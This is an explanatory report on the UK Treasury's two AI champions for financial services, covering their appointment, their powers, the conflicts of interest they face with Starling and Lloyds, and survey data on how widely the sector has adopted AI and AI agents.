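# The UK Government's AI Champions for Financial Services

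## Who governs AI in British finance

The UK's AI champions for financial services are two bank executives who advise the government on how banks, insurers and investment firms can use more artificial intelligence without harming their customers or the financial system. They are Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. HM Treasury announced their appointment on 20 January 2026 in *AI Champions appointed to help City safely seize AI opportunities*. In July 2026 they published the Financial Services AI Adoption Plan (the Adoption Plan), which contains ten recommendations for government, regulators and industry.

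The champions cannot make anyone carry out those recommendations. In *Financial Services*, a parliamentary answer of February 2026, Lord Livermore, then a Treasury minister, promised only that the government would "carefully consider" their proposals. The effect of their work therefore depends on the bodies that have power over British finance, and on how those bodies have chosen to treat AI.

### What "AI" covers in a bank

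Banks used AI long before chatbots, mostly in the form of machine learning. In machine learning, a programmer supplies past examples rather than writing out the rules for a decision as in ordinary software, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit the examples. Detecting card fraud is a typical use. The bank trains a model on old payments that it knows to be genuine or fraudulent. The model then scores each new payment, and the bank stops any whose score passes a threshold its staff have set. Credit scoring works in much the same way, with former borrowers as the examples.

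A large language model is a machine-learning model that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to follow instructions. Banks use such models in customer-service chatbots, which can explain a charge or tell a customer how to dispute a payment. A language model is harder for a bank to check in advance than a fraud model. Its answers are prose and can change with a small change in the question, whereas a fraud model produces a number that staff can later compare with what happened. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on the same kind of model, but they are general-purpose AI tools not built for finance, and no bank takes responsibility for what they tell people about money.

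An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Most agents today are language models with access to other software. A customer might tell one to keep their savings in the best-paying account, and the agent would compare rates, open an account and move the money. A mistake can therefore cause harm before anyone has read the output. Jessica Rusu is chief data officer at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. In *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, a speech to a fintech audience in April 2026, she predicted that "agentic commerce" would change how financial decisions and transactions happen.

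### The public bodies and their powers

Parliament makes the basic law. The main statute, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, forbids firms to carry on certain financial activities without authorisation. The Treasury prepares such legislation and, where an Act allows, makes detailed regulations itself. It uses that power to list the activities that need authorisation, which sets the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between regulated and unregulated business. The financial regulators' rules mostly apply only to firms inside the perimeter, so the maker of a chatbot that people ask about their pensions may not have to follow them. The Treasury can also designate a technology supplier as a critical third party, which lets the regulators oversee the services the supplier sells to the financial sector.

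The champions report to the Economic Secretary, the Treasury minister for financial services, whom the industry also calls the City Minister. According to HM Treasury's *Economic Secretary to the Treasury*, the minister handles relations with the regulators, financial stability policy, and the sector's growth and competitiveness. The minister therefore has to weigh a champion's case for faster adoption against the risks.

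The City minister has changed often. Emma Reynolds held the post when the Treasury promised a champion in July 2025, and Lucy Rigby held it when the Treasury made the appointments. Rachel Blake took over on 14 May 2026, and Rigby returned on 22 July, as Angeloni reported in *Lucy Rigby re-appointed as City minister in Burnham government* (2026). The champions published the Adoption Plan on 14 July, about a week before Blake left the post. John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as Chancellor in the same month, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

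Two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), write most of the rules that a bank must follow from day to day, under powers given by Parliament. The PRA is part of the Bank of England and supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Each regulator can fine a firm or restrict its business, and Starling and Lloyds answer to both. A faulty credit model would concern the FCA more if it unfairly rejected good applicants, and the PRA more if it approved so many bad loans that the bank might fail. The wider Bank of England monitors risks to the financial system as a whole and makes binding rules for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. In May 2025 the Bank and the FCA set up an Artificial Intelligence Consortium to hear from the industry. According to *The AI Revolution* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, its subjects include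 the dependence of many firms on the same few model suppliers and the chance that AI could speed up contagion in markets.

The Treasury does not write the FCA's or the PRA's rules, but ministers can put pressure on both regulators. HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy*, published in July 2025, gives several examples. Ministers promised to cut the legal deadline for authorising a new firm from six months to four. They also planned to make both regulators publish long-term strategies that take account of the government's "remit letters", which set out its economic priorities. The Chancellor asked the FCA to report within about ten weeks on industry complaints about one of its rules. Such pressure can influence a regulator a great deal, but a champion who has persuaded the Economic Secretary that an FCA rule needs changing may still have to wait for the FCA to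 agree.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law on organisations of every kind, including banks. It cannot make new law, but it publishes guidance, can order an organisation to change how it handles data, and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its work affects AI in banking because banks train and run their models on customer records. *FCA Approach to AI*, by the law firm Herrington Carmichael, notes that data protection law also restricts some automated decisions. For instance, a bank that lets software alone refuse a loan must let the applicant contest the refusal and have a person review it. The ICO and the FCA meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, along with the competition and communications regulators. In July 2026 the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.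 *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, from Privacy Laws & Business, reported that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the ICO.

The Treasury Committee is a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It can hold inquiries, question ministers and regulators in public and publish conclusions, but it cannot make rules. Its influence comes from the need for ministers and regulators to answer it. In January 2026 the Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Treasury made its first designations in July, though the timing alone does not prove that the Committee caused them.

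### General rules and no AI rulebook

British regulators apply existing rules to firms' use of AI, as they do with any other technology. None of the bodies above has written a rulebook for AI in finance, and the UK has no general AI statute. The European Union does have one, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The FCA describes its approach as based on principles and focused on outcomes, and states in its published account of it, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI."

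A lender that uses a machine-learning model to price its loans must, under the FCA's Consumer Duty, offer fair value and act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The same duty applies if a person sets the prices. A more prescriptive rulebook might specify which data the model may use and how often the lender must test it, but the Consumer Duty leaves the lender to work out which tests would show that it has met its obligations.

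The approach goes back to the previous, Conservative government. In a white paper of March 2023, ministers proposed five principles for AI in every sector:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government left each regulator to apply the white paper's principles in its own field, and later asked the regulators to explain by the end of April 2024 how they would do so. The FCA and the PRA both replied that their existing rules already largely covered the principles. The FCA matched each principle to parts of its handbook. For accountability it cited, among other things, the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm, and for redress it cited its rules on handling complaints. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 has neither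 endorsed nor revisited the white paper, according to Latham & Watkins, but its own policy is broadly similar.

The FCA's main argument against detailed rules is that AI changes every few months, so the rules would soon be out of date and firms would spend effort complying with requirements that no longer protected anyone. The industry has tended to agree. When the FCA, the PRA and the Bank consulted on AI in 2022, respondents thought that neither a regulatory definition of AI nor specific obligations would help.

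But those respondents also wanted examples of good practice and guidance that regulators would update often. The weakness of an outcome-based system is that a firm has to judge for itself what a broad duty means for a new tool, and may learn that it misjudged only when a supervisor disagrees. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee wrote that firms had "little practical clarity on how to apply existing rules to their AI usage". The regulators rejected the Committee's description of them as passive, though the FCA confirmed that it would publish more guidance. The Committee had the stronger case on clarity, because firms had been asking for it since the 2022 consultation.

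The FCA has not ruled out going further. In 2024 it wrote that its approach would develop with the speed, scale and complexity of AI, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, accepted that AI was moving faster than traditional regulation. He concluded in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that the FCA should pay more attention to competition, collaboration and risks across the whole system. In July 2026 the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance, recommended no new AI-specific regulation, but suggested that the FCA consider whether it needs new powers over system-wide risks, which supervising one firm at a time cannot catch.

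### Where the idea of a champion came from

If the rules stay as they are, a government that wants more AI in finance has to rely largely on persuasion, and the champions are one way to do that. The idea came from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. Ministers commissioned him within days of the 2024 election to write a national plan for AI. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) made 50 recommendations, many of them for things the state would do itself, such as buying computing power, opening public data and using AI in the health service.

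In Recommendation 48, a single sentence, Clifford called on the government to appoint "AI Sector Champions" in key industries such as life sciences, financial services and the creative industries. The champions would work with industry and government and develop AI adoption plans. The recommendation appears in a short chapter on what holds private firms back, which opens with an estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. Clifford attached no powers, budget or term of office to the role.

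Clifford wanted regulators to report every year on how they had enabled innovation with AI. If they still lacked the incentive to promote it, he suggested that ministers consider a central body with statutory powers to license trials of AI products, override sector regulations for them and take on the liability. Such a body would be far more powerful than a sector champion. Clifford also said that people would see AI agents "very soon", so he did not design the role with today's questions about agents and payments in mind.

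The government agreed to Recommendation 48 on the day Clifford's plan was published and set a delivery date of summer 2025. Clifford had left open where the champions would come from. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called for "industry leaders with AI-specific sector expertise", so they would come from the industries whose adoption of AI they were to promote. The Treasury was one of three departments responsible.

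The government promised a single AI champion for finance in its July 2025 Strategy, a ten-year plan to revive the sector. By the Treasury's figures, the sector was 7% smaller in real terms in 2024 than in 2010, while the rest of the economy had grown by 28%. Around 60% of the firms and other industry bodies that answered the Treasury's call for evidence had named the regulatory environment as the most important area of policy, and some felt that they needed a regulator's permission before exploring a new technology. The champion, one of the Strategy's remedies, would be "a catalyst for the adoption and innovation of AI in financial services" and would concentrate on three parts of the industry: asset management and wholesale services, insurance and reinsurance, and capital markets, including retail investment.

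The Treasury's description of the job is vaguer than Clifford's and covers a narrower field. Clifford wanted a written adoption plan, which an outsider could check, but the Treasury's description does not mention one. It gives growth as the purpose and treats better results for consumers as one way to achieve it. It omits financial stability, which is prominent elsewhere in the Strategy and which the Treasury added to the role when it made the appointments. The Strategy also includes a timetable with dozens of dated commitments, but appointing the champion is not among them.

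Ministers had undertaken to identify by summer 2025 where industry leaders could help. The July promise arguably met that deadline, but an appointment took another six months. The UK government's one-year update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) lists eight sector champions in place by January 2026, across the industries the government had singled out for growth, and 38 of Clifford's 50 actions as met. The champions for six other industries published their adoption plans on 8 June 2026, in Dungey, Yu and colleagues' *AI champions AI adoption plans*, about five weeks before the plan for finance came out. By then the Treasury had chosen two champions for finance, having promised one. Both work for banking groups, although everyday banking was not among the three areas the Strategy had picked out.

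## Appointing the champions: terms, powers and conflicts of interest

The Treasury named its two champions on 20 January 2026, the same day the Treasury Committee published its critical report on AI in finance. Lucy Rigby, then in her first spell as Economic Secretary, praised the champions' "deep, real-world experience of deploying AI safely at scale". They gained much of that experience at the banks that still employ them, and their advice could benefit or harm those banks.

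### Two bank technologists

Harriet Rees joined Starling, a digital bank, in 2018 to found its data science practice and is now its Group Chief Information Officer. According to HM Treasury's announcement, she leads data, engineering, information security and product development, and is responsible for operational resilience, the bank's ability to keep its services running when something breaks. Rohit Dhawan has been head of AI and advanced analytics at Lloyds Banking Group since 2024. He sets the group's strategy for AI and machine learning, and his teams cover behavioural science and AI ethics as well as engineering. Payment Expert's *UK government recruits Lloyds and Starling execs for AI strategy* (2026) ranked both banks among the most advanced AI operators in banking.

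The Treasury also presented both as people whom the Bank of England already consulted. It introduced Rees as co-chair of the Bank's AI Taskforce and a member of the AI Consortium, which the Bank runs with the FCA, and Dhawan as a fellow member of the Consortium. However, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* includes Rees but not Dhawan among its 26 members. The member listed from Lloyds is Suzanne Brink, the group's head of responsible AI. The list is undated, so Dhawan may have joined after the Bank compiled it or left before.

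Rees's seats matter more for judging the role. She advises the Treasury on what regulators should do about AI, and she co-chairs a taskforce at the Bank of England, which contains one of those regulators. That should help her propose things the Bank can carry out, but it also means that two public bodies hear from the same bank executive.

### What the Treasury asked for

Under HM Treasury's terms of reference, *AI Champions*, the Economic Secretary appointed Rees and Dhawan jointly from 20 January to 30 September 2026. Any extension requires the agreement of the Chancellor, who can also end the appointments for misconduct or if either champion becomes unable or unfit to do the job. The work is voluntary. The Treasury covers expenses but does not expect large ones.

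The champions talk to firms, regulators and others, and then give ministers and officials "advice and guidance" on where AI could grow in finance and what would help it grow. The terms give them no power to demand information from a firm, instruct an official or spend public money. Their sponsor, the civil servant who manages the relationship, is Matthew Cornford, the Treasury's Director of Financial Services. He has to meet them at least quarterly to make sure they deliver what the terms require, which guaranteed two or three meetings in their eight-month first term.

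The champions have no secretariat. Treasury policy teams provide "reasonable facilitation and support", so the officials who help the champions may later advise ministers on whether to accept their proposals. This makes the proposals more likely to seem workable to the Treasury and less likely to embarrass it.

The terms do not make clear what the champions had to produce. Clifford had wanted written adoption plans, and the champions wrote one, but the terms do not require it. They also give no time commitment, although under government guidance departments should include one when they announce this kind of appointment. Other departments have given time commitments. In a ministerial answer of December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the department listed one day a week for Clifford's advisory role and 26 days a year for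 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's role as chair of the International AI Safety Report.

An MP had put a similar question to the Treasury earlier that month. Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2025) records the minister's reply that each appointee's terms of reference set out the arrangements. That reply does not settle the question for the champions, who were appointed a few weeks later. An outsider cannot tell whether the Treasury secured a serious share of the two executives' time or an occasional meeting.

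The terms set a "particular focus" on four areas:

- insurance and reinsurance
- capital markets
- retail investment
- asset management and wholesale services

These are the priorities of the 2025 Strategy, with retail investment now listed separately. Current accounts, cards and loans are not on the list. Press coverage, however, emphasised banking. Computer Weekly's *UK government appoints banking tech bosses as AI champions* said the pair would guide the adoption of AI "in the banking sector", a natural inference from their job titles at banks.

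The mismatch is only partial. Lloyds owns Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance business, and some difficulties, such as reliance on a few cloud companies, are much the same for insurers and banks. However, neither champion's official biography mentions underwriting insurance, trading securities or managing a fund. To address this, the Treasury required them to consult, so the quality of their advice on the four priority areas depends on whom they listened to.

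The announcement and the terms also differ in emphasis. The Treasury said publicly that the champions would help firms to move quickly "while protecting consumers and financial stability". The terms mention neither consumers nor financial stability. They refer only to "safe and innovative adoption", so a champion who worked solely on growth would have met the written brief.

### An appointment without a competition

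Ministers fill many public posts, such as seats on the boards of public bodies, under the Cabinet Office's *Governance Code on Public Appointments*. The Commissioner for Public Appointments, whom the King appoints and who is independent of the government, checks these appointments against the code. Departments usually advertise the posts and run an open competition. The champions hold direct ministerial appointments. The UK government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments*, which preceded today's rules, states that the code's process does not apply to such appointments.

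The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments*, which the Cabinet Office had updated four days earlier, applied when Rigby chose the champions. Under the guidance, a minister can use any selection process and start with a single person in mind, but must consult Number 10 and the head of the department, and act rationally, fairly and without discrimination. The minister answers to Parliament for the choice. Officials should first advise in writing on why a direct appointment suits the role better than the alternatives, including open competition. The guidance also describes looking at several candidates as good practice. The Treasury did not say in its announcement whether Rigby had considered anyone else.

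The government justifies this freedom by limiting the length and powers of the roles. A direct appointment should usually last less than 18 months, with an extension of at most another 18, and departments may not delegate executive authority to the appointee. A champion's proposal has no effect until a minister, a regulator or a firm adopts it, so an informal selection process is easier to defend than it would be for board members of a public body, who can often take decisions that bind it.

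During the pandemic, ministers directly appointed the heads of NHS Test and Trace and the Vaccine Taskforce. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reported complaints that such appointments lacked a clear or transparent process. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Standards Matter 2* recommended that every department publish a list of its unregulated appointments. Practice has since improved, and anyone can now look up the champions' terms, dates and sponsor.

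An adviser without powers depends on the attention of ministers, who can lose interest. Koopman reports in *Healey’s startup adviser quits ahead of Budget over 'sideshow' treatment of entrepreneurs* (2026) that the Treasury's entrepreneurship adviser resigned in October 2026, complaining that ministers treated innovative companies as a "sideshow". Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026) shows that this post was also a direct appointment and was paid, so a fee does not guarantee ministers' attention. The champions have fared better so far. The law firm Freshfields reports in *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that when the Adoption Plan came out in July, the Treasury accepted its recommendations and promised to work on the next steps with regulators and industry.

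### The rules on conflicts of interest

The terms require Rees and Dhawan to declare conflicts of interest "in the usual way" for direct appointments and to work with Cornford to manage any actual, potential or perceived conflicts. They must also comply with any measures set by the Treasury's Permanent Secretary, its most senior official. A champion with a financial interest in a matter must withdraw from discussing or deciding it.

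The rule for non-financial interests is much looser. A champion with such an interest that might suggest a danger of bias must not take part "as Chair", but the terms do not make either champion chair of anything. The phrase looks like a leftover from rules for a board. Read literally, the rule leaves both champions free to advise on any matter where their interest is not financial.

The government's model appointment letter, which departments can adapt, is stricter. Under it, appointees must withdraw where they stand to gain or lose money, or where any other interest "might suggest a danger of bias", whether or not they are chairing. They are also responsible for ensuring that nobody could reasonably perceive a conflict. If the Treasury sent Rees and Dhawan letters based on this model, the stricter rule also binds them. The public cannot check whether it did, because departments must publish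 the terms of reference but need only keep the letter on file.

Much then depends on what counts as a financial interest, which the terms do not define. On a narrow reading, it means something like personal shares in a company that the advice would favour. A broader reading would include a salary, and any bonus or shares, from an employer whose profits depend on the policy. The broader reading is closer to how most people think about bias, but it would have barred the champions from discussing much of their own plan. Ministers cannot have wanted that when they appointed two serving bank executives to advise on bank regulation. They must have meant to manage the conflict rather than avoid it, which works best when the details of the conflict are public.

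The Treasury has disclosed very little about the champions' interests. The announcement's only sentence on the subject states that the Treasury followed "established processes" for declaring and managing them. It does not list any interests, and no declaration by either champion appears to be public. This is within the rules, because the model letter lets each department decide whether to publish. The letter also warns appointees that the department could have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist or an MP could request it.

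The government's guidance also sorts direct appointments by risk. Higher-risk appointments may include roles in a high-profile policy area or close to ministerial decisions. For these, a senior official should interview the candidate about conflicts of interest, and the Permanent Secretary should assess the conflicts for the Secretary of State. For lower-risk appointments, the interview is optional. The announcement did not disclose how the Treasury had classed the champions. The fuller check would have been the sensible choice, because AI in finance is a high-profile area and the announcement came on the same day as a critical report by MPs.

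### Advising on chatbots that compete with banks

General-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT answer questions about money that people might otherwise ask their bank. One of the champions' ten recommendations is that the FCA should assess the guidance these tools give, including answers that resemble regulated financial advice. Starling's conversational AI helper, Starling Assistant, competes with these tools. On 20 August 2026, five weeks after the Adoption Plan appeared, the bank added a set of "smart tools" to the assistant and planned to release new ones every week (Faridi, 2026, *UK's Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools To Improve Financial Management*).

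If the FCA's assessment led to tighter rules for outside chatbots, Starling's rivals would have to bear compliance costs that Starling already bears. The plan went out under both champions' names, and Rees leads product development at Starling, so the subject is close to her own work. The terms of reference would probably not require her to withdraw unless the Treasury counted her pay as a financial interest, but she would find it hard to justify not withdrawing under the wording of the model letter.

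The recommendation may still be a good one. A person with no link to any bank could worry about customers who act on a chatbot's mistakes, and could reasonably ask the regulator to look into it. The champions proposed an assessment, which the FCA would carry out with its own staff and which might find no need for new rules. The FCA's independence is a better safeguard here than anything in the terms, but it protects only the final decision. By then the champions have already influenced which questions the regulator takes up, so readers of the plan should know that one author's employer sells a rival service.

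### Advising on suppliers their employers use

Banks buy much of their AI and cloud computing from other companies. The Adoption Plan urges faster use of the critical third party powers and an industry-led scheme for checking suppliers' AI. Banks would benefit from both, since each bank now has to examine its suppliers largely alone and at its own expense. The public would also benefit if supplier failures stopped people from paying their bills less often. Any bank executive would have an interest in these proposals, but it would be roughly the same as the customers' interest.

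A harder case arose in October 2026, when Starling announced an AI model that it would train on more than 15 billion anonymised transactions, initially to improve fraud detection. DIGIT's *Starling Claims UK First With Sovereign Banking AI Model* (2026) reports that the bank is developing it with the American chipmaker Nvidia on infrastructure owned by the British cloud company Civo. The day after the announcement, City AM published an interview in which Rees warned that banks relying on Amazon, Microsoft and Google were exposed to political disruption. *Starling warns UK risks being 'second in the queue' on AI* (Koopman, 2026) introduced her as both Starling's chief information officer and the Treasury's AI champion. Rees called the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund "really not a lot of money" and urged ministers to put more into British AI infrastructure.

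More public money for British infrastructure could well help companies like Civo, and a stronger Civo would be good for Starling. Yet the conflict rules barely cover press interviews. They require a champion to withdraw from the discussion or determination of a matter, which most naturally means discussion inside government. They do not require her to separate her two roles in the press, or to point out that a policy she favours might help her bank's new supplier. Readers could work out the connection here because the article covered both Starling's deal and Rees's appeal.

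Her argument deserves an answer on its merits. Backup systems can deal with a data centre failure, but they are less useful if a foreign government orders a provider to stop serving British banks. The technology trade body techUK took a different view in *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), arguing that sovereignty lies in the "capability, control and choice" that firms exercise, not in owning every layer of the technology. techUK represents technology companies and has its own interests. Because informed people disagree and public money is at stake, a minister would want to keep Starling's contracts in mind when weighing Rees's advice, and Lloyds's contracts when weighing Dhawan's advice on any of the bank's suppliers.

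### The case for practitioners, and for more of them

The argument for choosing people like Rees and Dhawan is that they have had to get AI systems past risk committees and regulators, so they know which obstacles come from the rules and which from a firm's own caution. A civil servant or an academic would have to learn this from firms, which have an incentive to blame the regulator. One IT professional in banking told Computer Weekly that technologists would also be more "forthright". The role is unpaid, so it costs the government almost nothing, but it favours people whose employers are willing to let them do it.

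The most common criticism was that two champions were too few. The same IT professional wanted more people from the big banks and some from AI companies. Chris Skinner, a commentator on financial technology, welcomed the choice of Starling and Lloyds but pointed to "more innovative firms" such as Revolut, and asked why the government had picked nobody from Microsoft or Alphabet, Google's parent company.

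Two champions is generous by the scheme's standards, since each of the six adoption plans that Dungey and colleagues published in June came from a single industry champion. But finance covers businesses as different as pension funds and card issuers, and the Treasury had singled out four areas in which neither champion mainly works. Someone from an insurer or asset manager would have filled a more obvious gap than someone from another bank. Someone from Microsoft or Google would have brought knowledge of how the models work but created a sharper conflict of interest, because the champions were to advise on how far regulators should oversee those companies.

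The AI Consortium is an example of the alternative. Its members include two insurers, three academic institutions, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as well as banks, so a member who argues for an employer's interest is likely to face someone with an opposing one. Such a body is slower and tends towards cautious agreement, whereas ministers wanted a "catalyst". The Consortium's list does not include a consumer organisation, and the critics in Computer Weekly did not mention one either, although it might have been the most useful check on two bankers.

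The government has mainly replied that the champions consult widely and that ministers decide. When a peer asked in February how using outside industry expertise fitted with a policy of safe AI, Livermore answered that the champions would engage with experts and regulators, and that the government would weigh the risks and benefits before acting. He did not mention conflicts of interest. There is good evidence of the consultation. Rees and Dhawan's *AI Adoption Plan* drew on engagement across the sector, and techUK, which put its members' views to the champions, described the process as extensive in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Wide consultation reduces the risk that two people will miss what matters to insurers or fund managers. It does less to address bias, because most of the firms they consulted would like lighter burdens for themselves and closer oversight of their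 suppliers.

On its page for the plan, the government calls the champions "independent". They are independent of the government, which neither employs nor pays them, but not of the financial industry, and ministers chose them because of their ties to it.

### A second term, and an unexplained gap

The first term ended on 30 September 2026. Eight weeks later Rigby, by then back as Economic Secretary, announced that both champions would continue. Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026) says she made the announcement at a techUK summit on AI sovereignty, evidently the one on 25 November where techUK had billed her as a keynote speaker. Telecompaper's *UK govt extends appointment of Financial Services AI Champions* reports that the new term runs to the end of July 2027. That brings the total to just over 18 months, well within the limit on extensions. The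 Chancellor, by then John Healey, had to agree to the reappointment.

It is unclear what status Rees and Dhawan had in between. Under the model letter, an appointment lapses automatically on its end date unless both sides have agreed a later one. The Treasury may have agreed a short extension in September without announcing it, or the appointments may have lapsed and begun again in November. Business Quarter used both "extends" and "reappointed", so its wording fits either possibility. City AM called Rees the Treasury's champion in an interview published on 15 October. If her appointment had lapsed, she no longer held that role and the conflict rules did not apply to her. A dated notice from the Treasury would show which happened.

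The job has also changed. In the first term the champions gathered views and wrote recommendations. In the second they are to focus on implementing them, and Business Quarter describes them as coordinating the sector's implementation programme. This role fits less well with the rules on direct appointments, which the Cabinet Office revised in June 2026. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) now describes such roles as "non-recurring" as well as short-term. Like the earlier version, it tells officials to watch for duties that might seem "executive or quasi-executive".

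Coordination need not cross that line, because only the government and the regulators can change law, regulation and supervision. But a champion who persuades firms to adopt a common standard for suppliers or payments may affect the market more than one who writes a report, and may more directly affect competitors of the champion's own employer. The conflict rules of January 2026 were written for advisers. If the Treasury has kept them unchanged for the second term, they will cover the champions' discussions with ministers better than their dealings with other firms.

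## How much AI finance uses, and whether oversight keeps up

The champions' brief assumes that financial firms could use more AI than they do now, and that the authorities could keep track of the resulting risks. Official surveys give widely different figures for how much AI the firms already use. In the first months of 2026, the Treasury Committee and the Bank of England argued over whether the authorities were doing enough about the risks.

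### Three surveys by the regulators

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI roughly every two years. Among the firms that replied, 58% used AI in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Some of the increase may come from changes in the survey's scope and in which firms answered.

The 2022 survey covered machine learning, which a further 14% of respondents planned to use. By 2024 the regulators had widened the subject to AI, which the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) defines as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines", including systems that learn, make decisions or solve problems. A firm could report using AI because it had an old fraud model, or because its staff used a chatbot to draft emails, so some of the rise since 2022 may come from the broader wording.

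Almost three-quarters of the 118 replies to the 2024 survey came from UK banks and building societies (50), insurers (19) and international banks (18). The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, most of them far smaller than a bank. All but one of the insurers and all but one of the international banks used AI, compared with 57% of the exchanges, payment companies and similar firms.

The regulators ran the next survey in July 2026, and any firm could take part. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Berchem (2026) encouraged all firms to complete it before it closed on 31 July. The regulators published the results on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, and that the regulators warned that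 differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years.

Even if both groups of firms had been random samples, the 11-point rise since 2024 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. But the firms volunteered, and those with an AI programme have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire about AI than those without one. Use of AI has very probably grown, but the surveys are not reliable enough to show how fast.

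The headline adoption figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI, because a firm counts as a user whether it has one AI system or a hundred. In 2024 the median respondent had nine uses for AI, while the median large UK bank had 39 and the median large international bank 49. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance to the business and only 16% as high.

The kind of AI in use has changed more clearly than the number of users. In 2024, 17% of uses involved foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In 2026, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the systems firms reported. The two categories differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain such a wide gap.

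### What firms let AI agents do

Of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within 12 months. Only 105 of the 196 respondents completed that version, which contained the detailed questions about agents, so the 80% represents about 84 firms. If none of the other 91 had deployed agents, which is unlikely, 43% of all respondents would have done so.

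Much also depends on what a firm calls an agent. The same 80% reported agents that support decisions, which can mean software that researches a question and recommends an answer while a person does the rest. Firms could report several levels of autonomy, and the figures fall quickly as the autonomy increases:

| What the agent does | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Supports a person's decision | 80% |
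| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acts with some autonomy, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement in real time | 2% |

Between 46% and 70% of these firms therefore used agents that act rather than advise, depending on how much the answers overlap. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents is about two firms.

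The most common agents helped staff with office work or wrote code. About 16% of respondents used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. Financial firms had adopted agents widely by mid-2026 but had mostly kept them away from decisions that could lose a customer's money.

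Firms' own controls look weaker than their policies. DIGIT reports that 94% of full-survey respondents had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews of their systems or tests for data leakage. A bank needs monitoring to find out whether criminals have changed their methods since it trained its fraud model. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they had, largely because they had bought it from someone else, and only 34% said they understood it completely.

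In 2024, firms named data protection as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, ahead of financial regulation such as the rules on resilience and outside suppliers and the FCA's Consumer Duty. Outside regulation, they worried most about whether the models were safe and robust, and next about finding skilled people. A champion could help with skills or unclear rules, but doubts about the models are harder to dispel by persuasion, and a cautious bank may be right to have them.

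### How both 75% and 21% can be true

The champions' Adoption Plan cites both the regulators' 75% and a much lower official figure from early 2025, when a survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 21% of businesses in finance and real estate used AI. Someone who saw only the 75% would wrongly think the champions were encouraging an industry that had already adopted AI, while someone who saw only the 21% would wrongly think they were trying to bring it to firms that had barely started.

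The surveys covered different populations. The regulators heard mainly from banks and insurers that chose to reply. The department aimed to represent UK businesses in general, most of which are small, and it grouped finance with real estate, so its figures for the sector include estate agents as well as investment firms.

Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, has since repeated the research. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers spoke by telephone to 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. The sample was designed to represent UK businesses as a whole, and the case studies include a mid-sized hotel and a coach company. This method shows why such a survey finds more firms without AI. A two-person mortgage broker might well answer a telephone call but would be much less likely to volunteer for a long questionnaire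 from the Bank of England.

A hypothetical sector of 1,000 financial firms shows how much firm size alone can affect estimates of AI use. Suppose 80 firms are large and 90% of them use AI, while 920 are small and 15% of them do.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Small firms | 920 | 138 | 15% |
| Whole sector | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| A survey answered by all 80 large firms and 20 small ones | 100 | 75 | 75% |

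In a well-run random sample of this sector, about 21% of firms would be using AI. In a voluntary survey that attracted every large firm and a few small ones, the figure would be 75%, even with no mistakes or false answers. If each large firm employs 1,000 people and each small one employs ten, 82% of the sector's staff work for a firm that uses AI.

The real surveys also differed in their sector definitions, dates and wording, so firm size may not explain the whole gap. The regulators' figure is more useful for judging risks to financial stability, because large firms hold most of the money and could do most of the damage. The government's figure is a better measure of how widely AI has spread. It suggests that help with adoption would do most for small brokers, advisers and lenders, but neither champion works for a firm of that kind.

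### What "tens of billions" would require

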